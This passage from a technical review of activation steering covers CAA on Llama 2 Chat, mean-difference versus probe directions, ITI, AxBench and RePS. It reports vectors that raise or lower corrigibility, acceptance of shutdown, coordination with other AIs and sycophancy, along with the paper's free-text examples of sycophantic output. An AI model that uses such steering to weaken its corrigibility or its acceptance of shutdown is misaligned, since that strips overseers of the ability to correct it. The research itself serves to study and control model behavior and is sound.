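Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which appeared in December 2023, replaces the single pair with a data set. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested it on Llama 2 Chat, a family of models that Meta had already trained with human feedback to follow instructions and avoid harm. (The conference version lists the same first author under another surname, as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).)

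Each pair in the data is one multiple-choice question with two different answers. One question for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, says that the model's developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. The positive prompt is the question followed by the letter A, and the negative prompt is identical except that it ends in B.

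The program records the residual stream at the letter, the last token of each prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), which applies the method to Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, gives the reason for using this position: through attention, the last token can gather information from everything before it. CAA then averages the differences over the whole data set $\mathcal{D}$:

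$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in\mathcal{D}} \left[a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n)\right]$$

Here $p$ is a question, $c_p$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behavior, $c_n$ is the other letter, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$. The data sets contained between 290 and 1,000 pairs.

Averaging removes a large error present in any single pair of this kind. The largest difference between the two prompts is that one ends in A and the other in B, which has nothing to do with corrigibility. Suppose the letter A contributes 4 to some activation and B contributes −4, while the corrigible answer contributes 1 and the other answer −1. When A is the corrigible answer, the difference is (4 + 1) − (−4 − 1) = 10, and eight of those ten units come from the letter. When B is the corrigible answer, the difference is (−4 + 1) − (4 − 1) = −6. The average of 10 and −6 is 2, which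 is the difference due to corrigibility, 1 − (−1). The letters cancel this way only if A and B are the corrigible answer about equally often.

As with the offset vectors, averaging also reduces variation specific to individual examples. If the questions are independent, averaging 290 pairs reduces this variation to about a seventeenth of its size in a single pair, and averaging 1,000 pairs reduces it to about a thirtieth. Both sides of a pair use the same question, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the subject matter before averaging.

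Averaging over more examples does not remove other differences that are correlated with the intended one across the data set. White's smile vector, which came from large sets of photographs, also made faces look less masculine, because women in the photographs smiled more often than men. Similarly, if every refusal in a data set were politely worded, the refusal vector would probably contain politeness too.

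### Steering Llama 2 Chat

When the model answers a new question, CAA adds the vector, times a chosen strength, to the residual stream of one layer at every position after the user's prompt, whereas ActAdd edits a few early positions. CAA therefore also edits the position that predicts the next word, where ActAdd's wedding vector had caused broken grammar. CAA probably avoids this problem because both prompts in a pair end in a letter inside brackets, so the model predicts the same next token for both, a closing bracket, and subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels the part that predicts it.

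Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found that layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. They tested seven behaviors. "Myopic reward" means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, and "sycophancy" means agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. They call another behavior "Survival Instinct", but in its examples and scoring instructions a high score means *accepting* being shut down, so the tables below label it "accepting being shut down".

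The first table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer that showed the behavior, over 50 questions not used to make the vector. The last two columns use a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You always refuse user requests".

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Prompt alone | Prompt and vector |
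|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

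Adding the vector raised five of the seven behaviors by 0.17 to 0.28 and refusal by 0.08. Sycophancy fell slightly in both this model and the smaller one, which seems inconsistent with the paper's claim that CAA steers every behavior tested. Subtracting the vector lowered all seven, some only slightly.

The vector alone beat the system prompt alone on four behaviors and lost on three, so neither is clearly stronger. Using both beat the prompt alone on five. The prompts were about a sentence long, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better ones might have eliminated the difference. The hallucination prompt, for instance, had no positive effect.

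Choosing between A and B is a narrow test for a vector made from A and B answers. Panickssery and colleagues therefore also asked the questions without options, let the 7-billion-parameter model write freely, and had GPT-4 rate how much of the behavior each answer showed, on a scale from 0 to 10. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the same multiple-choice data:

| Behavior | Original model | Vector added | Fine-tuning | Both |
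|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Myopic reward | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Accepting shutdown | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

The vectors also worked in free writing for most behaviors, but they didn't change refusal. Fine-tuning had a larger effect than the vectors on five of the seven behaviors. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model helped with three and made refusal less frequent. These results are for strength 1, but the paper's sample answers use strength 2, where the effect is easier to see. In one, the model with the sycophancy vector is asked about eating only dessert and calls it "a great idea". Much higher strengths damaged the text.

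Panickssery and colleagues interpret the sycophancy row as showing that fine-tuning failed to generalize from multiple choice to free writing. But the fine-tuned model chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the held-out multiple-choice questions, compared with about 50% expected from guessing, so it hadn't learned the behavior even in that format. They did not try to optimize the fine-tuning settings. A CAA vector took about five minutes to compute on one graphics processor, and fine-tuning took ten minutes on two.

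To test for side effects, they used 570 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cut down to two options each. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. With steering, this ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, which they describe as no significant effect. But guessing gives 0.5, so the worst case loses almost half of the model's margin over chance. Oddly, that case came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which should have made the model more accurate if anything.

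*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA adds the same vector whatever the model was already about to do, a limitation that better data can't fix. The result therefore depends on each prompt's starting activation as well as the steering strength. For example, if the model refuses whenever some activation exceeds 5 and the vector adds 3, a harmless question that starts at 1 ends at 4 and still gets an answer, while a borderline one that starts at 3 ends at 6 and gets a refusal.

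## Why did later methods drop optimization, and do direct comparisons support the choice?

Subtracting activations became the usual way to make a steering vector. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a neural network for particle physics, describes the difference between two class means as the most common choice for language models. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also adopts it, as the simpler and well-supported option. ActAdd dropped the optimizer to save time and computation. Whether the simpler vectors steer as well as optimized ones depends on the optimizer's objective.

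### The reasons given in 2023

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), a later version of the ActAdd paper, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues emphasize that their method needs no backward pass. It therefore runs on any machine that can run the model, even one too small to train it. The method needs as few as two prompts, and they found most of their published prompt pairs within minutes. To steer toward a new target, the user writes a new pair, whereas the sentence vectors of 2022 needed a new run of gradient descent for each target.

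These are strong reasons to abandon PPLM, whose gradients made GPT-2 about 50 times slower, but weaker reasons to abandon optimization altogether, because a soft prompt or REMEDI's matrix needs only one training run and no gradients afterwards. In a table of earlier work, Turner and colleagues wrongly list REMEDI among the methods that run a gradient search for every query.

ActAdd also involves optimization, but over two numbers, the layer and the strength, instead of the 1,600 in a GPT-2-XL activation. Turner and colleagues chose these two values by grid search, which tries combinations of preset settings, usually layers 6 to 24 and strengths 3 to 20.

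All of these reasons concern resources and convenience. The paper doesn't test whether a subtracted vector steers as well as an optimized one. Its toxicity and sentiment tables both compare ActAdd with prompting, FUDGE and the newer PREADD, and the toxicity table also includes Air-Decoding, another newer method. Neither table includes PPLM or the sentence vectors from 2022.

Other results suggest two further reasons for dropping the optimizer that Turner and colleagues did not give. First, an optimizer can return any vector that has the right effect on its training examples, even one that merely stores their words. A difference of activations is more constrained, because the model produced both activations while processing ordinary text. Second, the optimizer may add little. If a model represents a property as one fixed direction, subtraction finds that direction without a search.

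### Properties as directions

The idea that models represent properties this way is the linear representation hypothesis. Turner and colleagues state it in two parts. A network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space, and the direction for a feature such as love versus hate stays roughly the same across many kinds of input. In symbols,

$$h(x) = h_0 + \sum_k f_k(x)\, d_k$$

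where $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, $f_k(x)$ is how strongly text $x$ has that feature, and $h_0$ is the same for every text. Subtracting the activations on two texts removes $h_0$:

$$h(x_+) - h(x_-) = \sum_k \left[f_k(x_+) - f_k(x_-)\right] d_k$$

If the two texts differ only in feature 1, with strengths 1 and −1, the difference is $2d_1$. If they also differ in length or formality, the vector includes the directions for those features too, which is why CAA averages over many pairs.

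The second part of the hypothesis explains why a vector can be reused. A direction computed from "Love" and "Hate" can steer a restaurant review only if the model uses a similar direction when writing the review. Turner and colleagues take ActAdd's success as evidence that it does, at least for the prompts they examined.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested the hypothesis for the truth of simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France," in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To find out where the model stores the truth of a statement, they first gave the 13-billion-parameter model a prompt that ended by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. They then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Replacements at the statement's last word and full stop were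 among those that shifted the answer towards "TRUE", so they compared activations at the full stop.

In the two larger models, true and false statements of the same kind separated clearly along a line. In the 13-billion-parameter model, however, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" statements separated in opposite directions, so a vector that pushes one kind towards truth should push the other towards falsehood. Both kinds separated along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model, so the second part of the hypothesis, that different kinds of statement share a direction, held better there than in the 13-billion-parameter model.

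Marks and Tegmark suggest that a direction may represent how closely two things are associated instead of whether a statement is true. Paris and France are closely associated, which goes with truth in "Paris is in France" but with falsehood in "Paris is not in France". Suppose that, in the difference between true and false statements, association contributes 3 for plain statements and −3 for negated ones, while truth contributes 1 for both. A vector computed from plain statements alone would be three parts association to one part truth. Averaging over both kinds would leave only truth. CAA balances the answer letters A and B so that their contributions cancel in the same way.

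### When a gradient step adds a fixed direction

The hypothesis also explains when a gradient becomes unnecessary. Suppose a linear probe reads the property from the same layer that the user wants to edit. The probe multiplies the activation $h$ by a weight vector $w$, adds a constant $b$, and turns the result into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

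To steer as PPLM does, the user would follow the gradient of $\log p$. The derivative of $\log \sigma(s)$ is $1 - \sigma(s)$, and the derivative of $w \cdot h + b$ with respect to $h$ is $w$, so

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h} = (1 - p)\, w$$

The gradient is $0.8w$ when the probe gives a probability of 0.2 and $0.1w$ when it gives 0.9, so it always points along $w$ and only its length changes. If the program divides the gradient by its length, as PPLM does for sentiment, every step adds the same vector, and ten steps are the same as adding a vector ten times as long. The user could store $w$ once and skip the backward passes.

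PPLM can't use this shortcut because its classifier reads the output of the last layer, while its edit changes the key-value cache in every layer. If $F$ stands for everything the model computes between the edited activations and the classifier, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h} = (1 - p)\, J(h)^{\top} w$$

where $J(h)$ contains the derivatives of $F$'s outputs with respect to $h$. The layers are nonlinear, so these derivatives change with the text.

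For example, suppose the score is the product of two activations, $h_1 h_2$. Attention involves such products because it multiplies queries by keys. The gradient of the score is $(h_2, h_1)$. At the point (1, 3) it is (3, 1), so increasing the first activation raises the score. At (1, −3) it is (−3, 1), so increasing the first activation lowers the score. Adding the vector (3, 1) at the second point changes the activations to (4, −2) and lowers the score from −3 to −8. PPLM would avoid this by recomputing the gradient, but a fixed vector can't adapt. Subtraction therefore relies on the later layers responding to the property in much the same way on every text.

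### Why a good detector can be a poor steering direction

Even with a linear probe, the user can choose between two fixed directions, the probe's weights $w$ and the difference between the class means, $\delta$. The two can be very different.

Suppose each activation has two numbers. The means of the positive and negative examples differ by $\delta = (1, 0.2)$. Within each class, the two numbers vary independently and follow bell curves with variances of 1 and 0.01. The best linear classifier multiplies $\delta$ by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which here means dividing each difference by its variance:

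$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \left(\frac{1}{1},\; \frac{0.2}{0.01}\right) = (1, 20)$$

The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 5/(1.02 × 20.02) = 0.245, so they are about 76 degrees apart. The classifier relies on the second number because the gap between the classes is two standard deviations there and only one for the first number. Classifying along $w$ gets 87% of examples right, compared with 70% along $\delta$.

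For steering, reliability matters less. Adding $\delta$ moves the average negative example exactly onto the average positive one. A step of the same length along $w$, about (0.05, 1.02), barely changes the first number but moves the second by ten standard deviations, five times the gap between the classes. The probe then classifies the example as positive with near certainty, but ordinary text would hardly ever produce such an activation.

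Whether the model's behavior changes depends on which number the later layers use, and the probe wasn't trained to identify it. A step along $w$ is more efficient than the mean difference if those layers use only the second number, but it does almost nothing useful if they use only the first. The mean difference changes both numbers in the proportions in which real examples differ, which is a reasonable guess when nobody knows which one matters.

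The mean difference and the Fisher direction are optimal under different criteria. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* explains that the mean difference is the direction along which the class means lie farthest apart, while the Fisher criterion looks for a direction that separates the means and keeps each class narrow. For two classes with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the Fisher direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\delta$ is the mean difference. Both directions can be computed from a formula without gradient descent, so choosing the mean difference over a detector is a separate decision from dropping the optimizer. The paper also warns that a mean difference controls only the average response, so individual pairs can respond strongly in opposite directions and cancel out.

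Marks and Tegmark describe another way the directions can part. Suppose truth, $t$, lies along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature, $f$, lies along the overlapping direction (1, 1). An activation is then

$$h = t\,(1, 0) + f\,(1, 1) = (t + f,\; f)$$

If $f$ varies equally among true and false statements, it cancels from the mean difference, which points along (1, 0). A good detector uses (1, −1) instead, because subtracting the second number from the first leaves only $t$. But steering by adding (1, −1) to an activation raises $t$ by 2 and also lowers $f$ by 1.

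Marks and Tegmark therefore use the difference of means as their direction and apply the correction $\Sigma^{-1}$ only when classifying data of the same kind as the training data. With the correction, the method is linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier from the 1930s. They report that classifiers based on the mean difference generalized about as well as others, and that the mean-difference directions had more influence on the model's answers.

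### A comparison on truthful answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, compared the two directions on truthfulness. Their method, ITI, edits the outputs of attention heads, which are the parallel comparisons inside an attention layer. They used LLaMA-7B, the first version of Meta's model, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. ITI works as follows:

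1. The model reads each question together with a true or false answer, 5,918 combinations in all. A program records the output of every head at the last token.
2. For each head, the program trains a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time on held-out examples, while many heads did no better than guessing.
3. It selects the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in most experiments.
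4. For each selected head, it chooses a direction $\theta$ of length one and measures the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the head's activations along it.
5. As the model writes, the program adds $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the output of each selected head at every new token, where $\alpha$ is the strength.

ITI still uses an optimizer, in the form of the probes, to decide *where* to edit. For the direction, Li and colleagues tried both the probe's weights and the difference between the mean activations on true and false answers. They note that using the probe's weights is equivalent to one gradient step on the head's activation, as in the derivation above. They tuned the strength separately for each direction:

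| Direction | Strength α | True and informative | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't do well by answering "I have no comment" to everything. The mean difference improved the score by 11.8 percentage points and the probe direction by 4.3.

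The mean difference also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text much more than the probe direction did. This may be partly because ITI measures its steps in standard deviations, and a probe tends to put little weight on directions in which activations vary widely. In the example with two numbers, one standard deviation is 0.98 along the mean difference and 0.11 along the probe's weights, so the same $\alpha$ gives a step almost nine times as long along the mean difference. But Li and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for each direction, so they could have used larger steps along the probe direction if that had helped.

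With 5% of the questions, or about 41, ITI scored 43.5% and fine-tuning the whole model scored 36.1%. Putting solved examples in the prompt did better than either, at 49.5%, and adding ITI raised that to 51.4%. The edit also carried over to other question sets, raising accuracy on MMLU from 35.7% to 40.2%.

Once Li and colleagues have computed the edit, applying it takes almost no extra computation. The edit adds the same vector at every token, so a user can write it into a layer's bias terms, which are constants the layer already adds. This changes the stored model but has the same effect as editing its activations while it runs.

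Subtraction clearly wins here, but only on one model and one kind of task, and against a probe trained only to classify activations. ITI doesn't test the approach used by the 2022 sentence vectors and REMEDI, which used an optimizer to adjust the edit until the model's *output* changed as desired.

### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both uses of the optimizer at a much larger scale. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and two in the 9-billion-parameter version. The steered model has to bring up a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while still answering the user's question.

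Each concept comes with 144 training examples. In half of them, GPT-4o mini answers an instruction and works the concept into its answer. In the other half, the Gemma model answers other instructions normally. To test a method, Wu and colleagues steered the model on ten everyday instructions at 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, $s_c$, for following the instruction, $s_i$, and for fluency, $s_f$. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

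$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of zero makes the overall score zero. A model that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the question therefore scores zero.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could detect a concept in a text. The detection score below is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Both columns are averages over the four locations:

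| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector (SSV) | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Prompting | – | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe were equally good detectors, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. This is consistent with ITI's results and with the argument that a detector's weights need not be a good direction for steering.

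Sparse autoencoders gave a similar result. These networks learn thousands of directions from a model's activations without labels, and other software writes a description of each one. AxBench takes its concepts from these descriptions. When Wu and colleagues replaced the direction described with the one that best detected each concept in the training examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found, across 50 behaviors, no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference between classes and how well the vector steered.

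The vectors optimized through the model's output had both the best and the worst scores among the single vectors. SSV searches for one vector that maximizes the probability of the 72 answers with the concept. This is the same objective as in sentence recovery, but with many answers instead of one sentence. SSV almost always failed. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also trains a vector to make these answers probable, but it trains the vector as a detector too. During training, the strength of the edit depends on how strongly the vector detects the concept in the text. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the mean difference.

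LoReFT did better still. It also leaves the weights frozen, but it computes its edit from the current activations with a small trained function instead of using a fixed vector. LoRA trains a small addition to the weights. Prompting beat all of them on average, especially on the larger model. Another language model had written the prompts for each concept.

AxBench probably understates what subtraction can do. The two examples in a CAA pair share a question, but in AxBench the examples with and without the concept respond to different instructions, and different models wrote the answers. The mean difference therefore probably includes some of the contrast in style between GPT-4o mini and Gemma. But this can't explain the whole gap to ReFT-r1, because ReFT-r1 learned from the same collection of examples.

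### Better training for a single vector

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (May 2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues returned to the single vector and found that SSV's low score reflected poor training more than any limit on what one vector can do. A vector trained at only one strength may not work when a user scales it up or down, so they drew a random strength for each training example. Apart from this change and new tuning, their simplest objective was the same as SSV's, to make answers with the concept probable. It averaged 0.65 over the same four locations, compared with 0.026 for SSV.

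They then compared this objective with two others that learn from preferences. Each of their 72 training pairs per concept contains two answers to the same instruction, $y^c$ with the concept and $y$ without it. Bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a vector to make $y^c$ more probable and $y$ less probable than in the unsteered model. When training reverses the vector's sign, it also reverses which answer is preferred.

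Wu and colleagues suspected that the comparison with the unsteered model holds BiPO back, because a steered answer is often one that the unsteered model would almost never write. Their own method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), compares the two answers directly. If $p_v$ is the model's probability with the vector added, $p$ its probability without it, and $|y|$ the length of an answer in tokens, RePS trains the vector to raise

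$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y^c|}\log p_v(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_v(y \mid x)$$

$$\beta^{+} = \max\left(\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y^c \mid x),\; 1\right)$$

The weight $\beta^{+}$ is large when the unsteered model assigns a much lower probability to the answer with the concept than to the normal answer. Suppose $x$ is a programming question, the normal answer has a log-probability of −60, and an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge has a log-probability of −100. The weight is then 40, so raising the average log-probability of the bridge answer's tokens counts 40 times as much as lowering that of the normal answer's tokens by the same amount.

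The scores below are for single vectors at the four AxBench locations, with prompting for comparison:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Probable answers, random strengths | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
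| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

RePS scored 2.5 to 4 times as high as the mean difference, the strongest result for optimization in these comparisons. BiPO scored below the mean difference at three of the four locations, so training through the output doesn't guarantee a better vector. On this task, the objective and training procedure mattered more than whether the vector was optimized.

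Wu and colleagues copied the mean-difference scores from AxBench, which computed them from unmatched examples. Nobody computed a mean difference from the 72 matched pairs used to train the vectors, although this would have been easy and the fairest comparison. Wu and colleagues also tried 72 combinations of training settings for each objective. Still, better data would have to more than double the mean-difference score to match that of the trained vectors.

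On two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, RePS vectors scored 1.23 and 1.27, while prompting scored 1.49 and 1.55. The simpler objective scored 1.22 and 1.23, so learning from preferences gave only a small advantage on these models. Wu and colleagues did not test a mean difference on either one.

A trained vector can also suppress a concept. To do this, RePS removes the part of each activation that points along the vector $w$:

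$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\max(h \cdot w,\, 0)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If $w = (2, 0)$, the removal changes $h = (3, 5)$ to (0, 5) but leaves $h = (−3, 5)$ unchanged. RePS trains the vector with this removal, but for the suppression tests Wu and colleagues added the vector with a negative strength. In ordinary use, telling the model to avoid a concept worked better than the vector. When users told the model to ignore its instructions, the vector worked better, scoring 0.870 on the 12-billion-parameter model compared with at most 0.427 for the instruction. Users can write text that counters an instruction in the prompt, but they can't switch off an edit to the activations that way. Again, the comparison did not include a mean-difference vector.

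### Searching without a target behavior

Optimization can also find vectors for behaviors that nobody has specified. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector $v$ at an early layer and train it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\max_{v} \sum_{t} \left\lVert h_t^{\text{later}}(v) - h_t^{\text{later}}(0) \right\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } \lVert v \rVert = R$$

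where the sum runs over the tokens of a prompt, $h_t^{\text{later}}(v)$ is the later activation with the vector added, and $R$ is a fixed length. Without the limit on length, the search could simply make the vector larger. With it, the search has to find a direction to which the later layers are unusually sensitive. Random vectors of the same length usually have little effect.

One prompt is enough, and the user needs no example of the behavior. Different random starting points can lead to different vectors, and the user reads the steered text to find out what each vector does. Subtraction can't replace the optimizer here because the user would first have to know which two kinds of text to compare.

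### Costs and remaining comparisons

The 2023 argument that optimization takes too much compute still holds, but it is weaker for vectors that people use many times. In AxBench, the mean difference needs one forward pass for each of 144 examples. RePS needs 72 pairs, repeated forward and backward passes, and a search for good settings, though that search isn't necessary for every concept. Adding a finished RePS vector takes no more compute than adding any other. Wu and colleagues put the cost of writing one example at less than $0.00006, or under one cent for a set of 144.

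*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes trained vectors as capable of strong control but harder to train and interpret, with more settings to choose. It keeps the simple vector and uses the geometry of the activations to predict which concepts will be difficult to steer. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) instead trains the vector and the strength of the edit together.

Subtraction can also be improved without gradients. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that steering with a whole vector changes helpful and harmful numbers together. Their method, AUSteer, scores each number in an activation separately, by the fraction of example pairs in which it is higher for the good example than for the bad one. A number that is higher in 90 of 100 pairs scores 0.9, however large or small the differences are, so a few extreme pairs can't dominate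 the score as they can an average. AUSteer then edits at most 100 of the highest-scoring numbers. It multiplies each one by a factor instead of adding a constant, so the size of the edit depends on the input.

In a motivating experiment, Feng and colleagues edited one attention head in Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested the model on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 70.5% without steering, 71.6% with ITI and 74.5% when they changed a single number. That number was the best of about 32 they tried, so some of its advantage may be luck. Still, the result suggests that a method without gradient training can do better than the usual mean difference.

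The mean difference has done best in comparisons with probes, on truthful answers and on AxBench's concepts. Vectors trained through the model's output have done best at working a given concept into a long answer, when they had dozens of examples and a good training procedure. The AxBench concepts often concern particular words, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so these results may not carry over to broader behaviors such as sycophancy. The comparisons also don't cover the case ActAdd was designed for, where a user has only two prompts and a few minutes. AxBench and the RePS experiments both leave out PPLM and the offset vectors of 2022, the methods that subtraction originally replaced.
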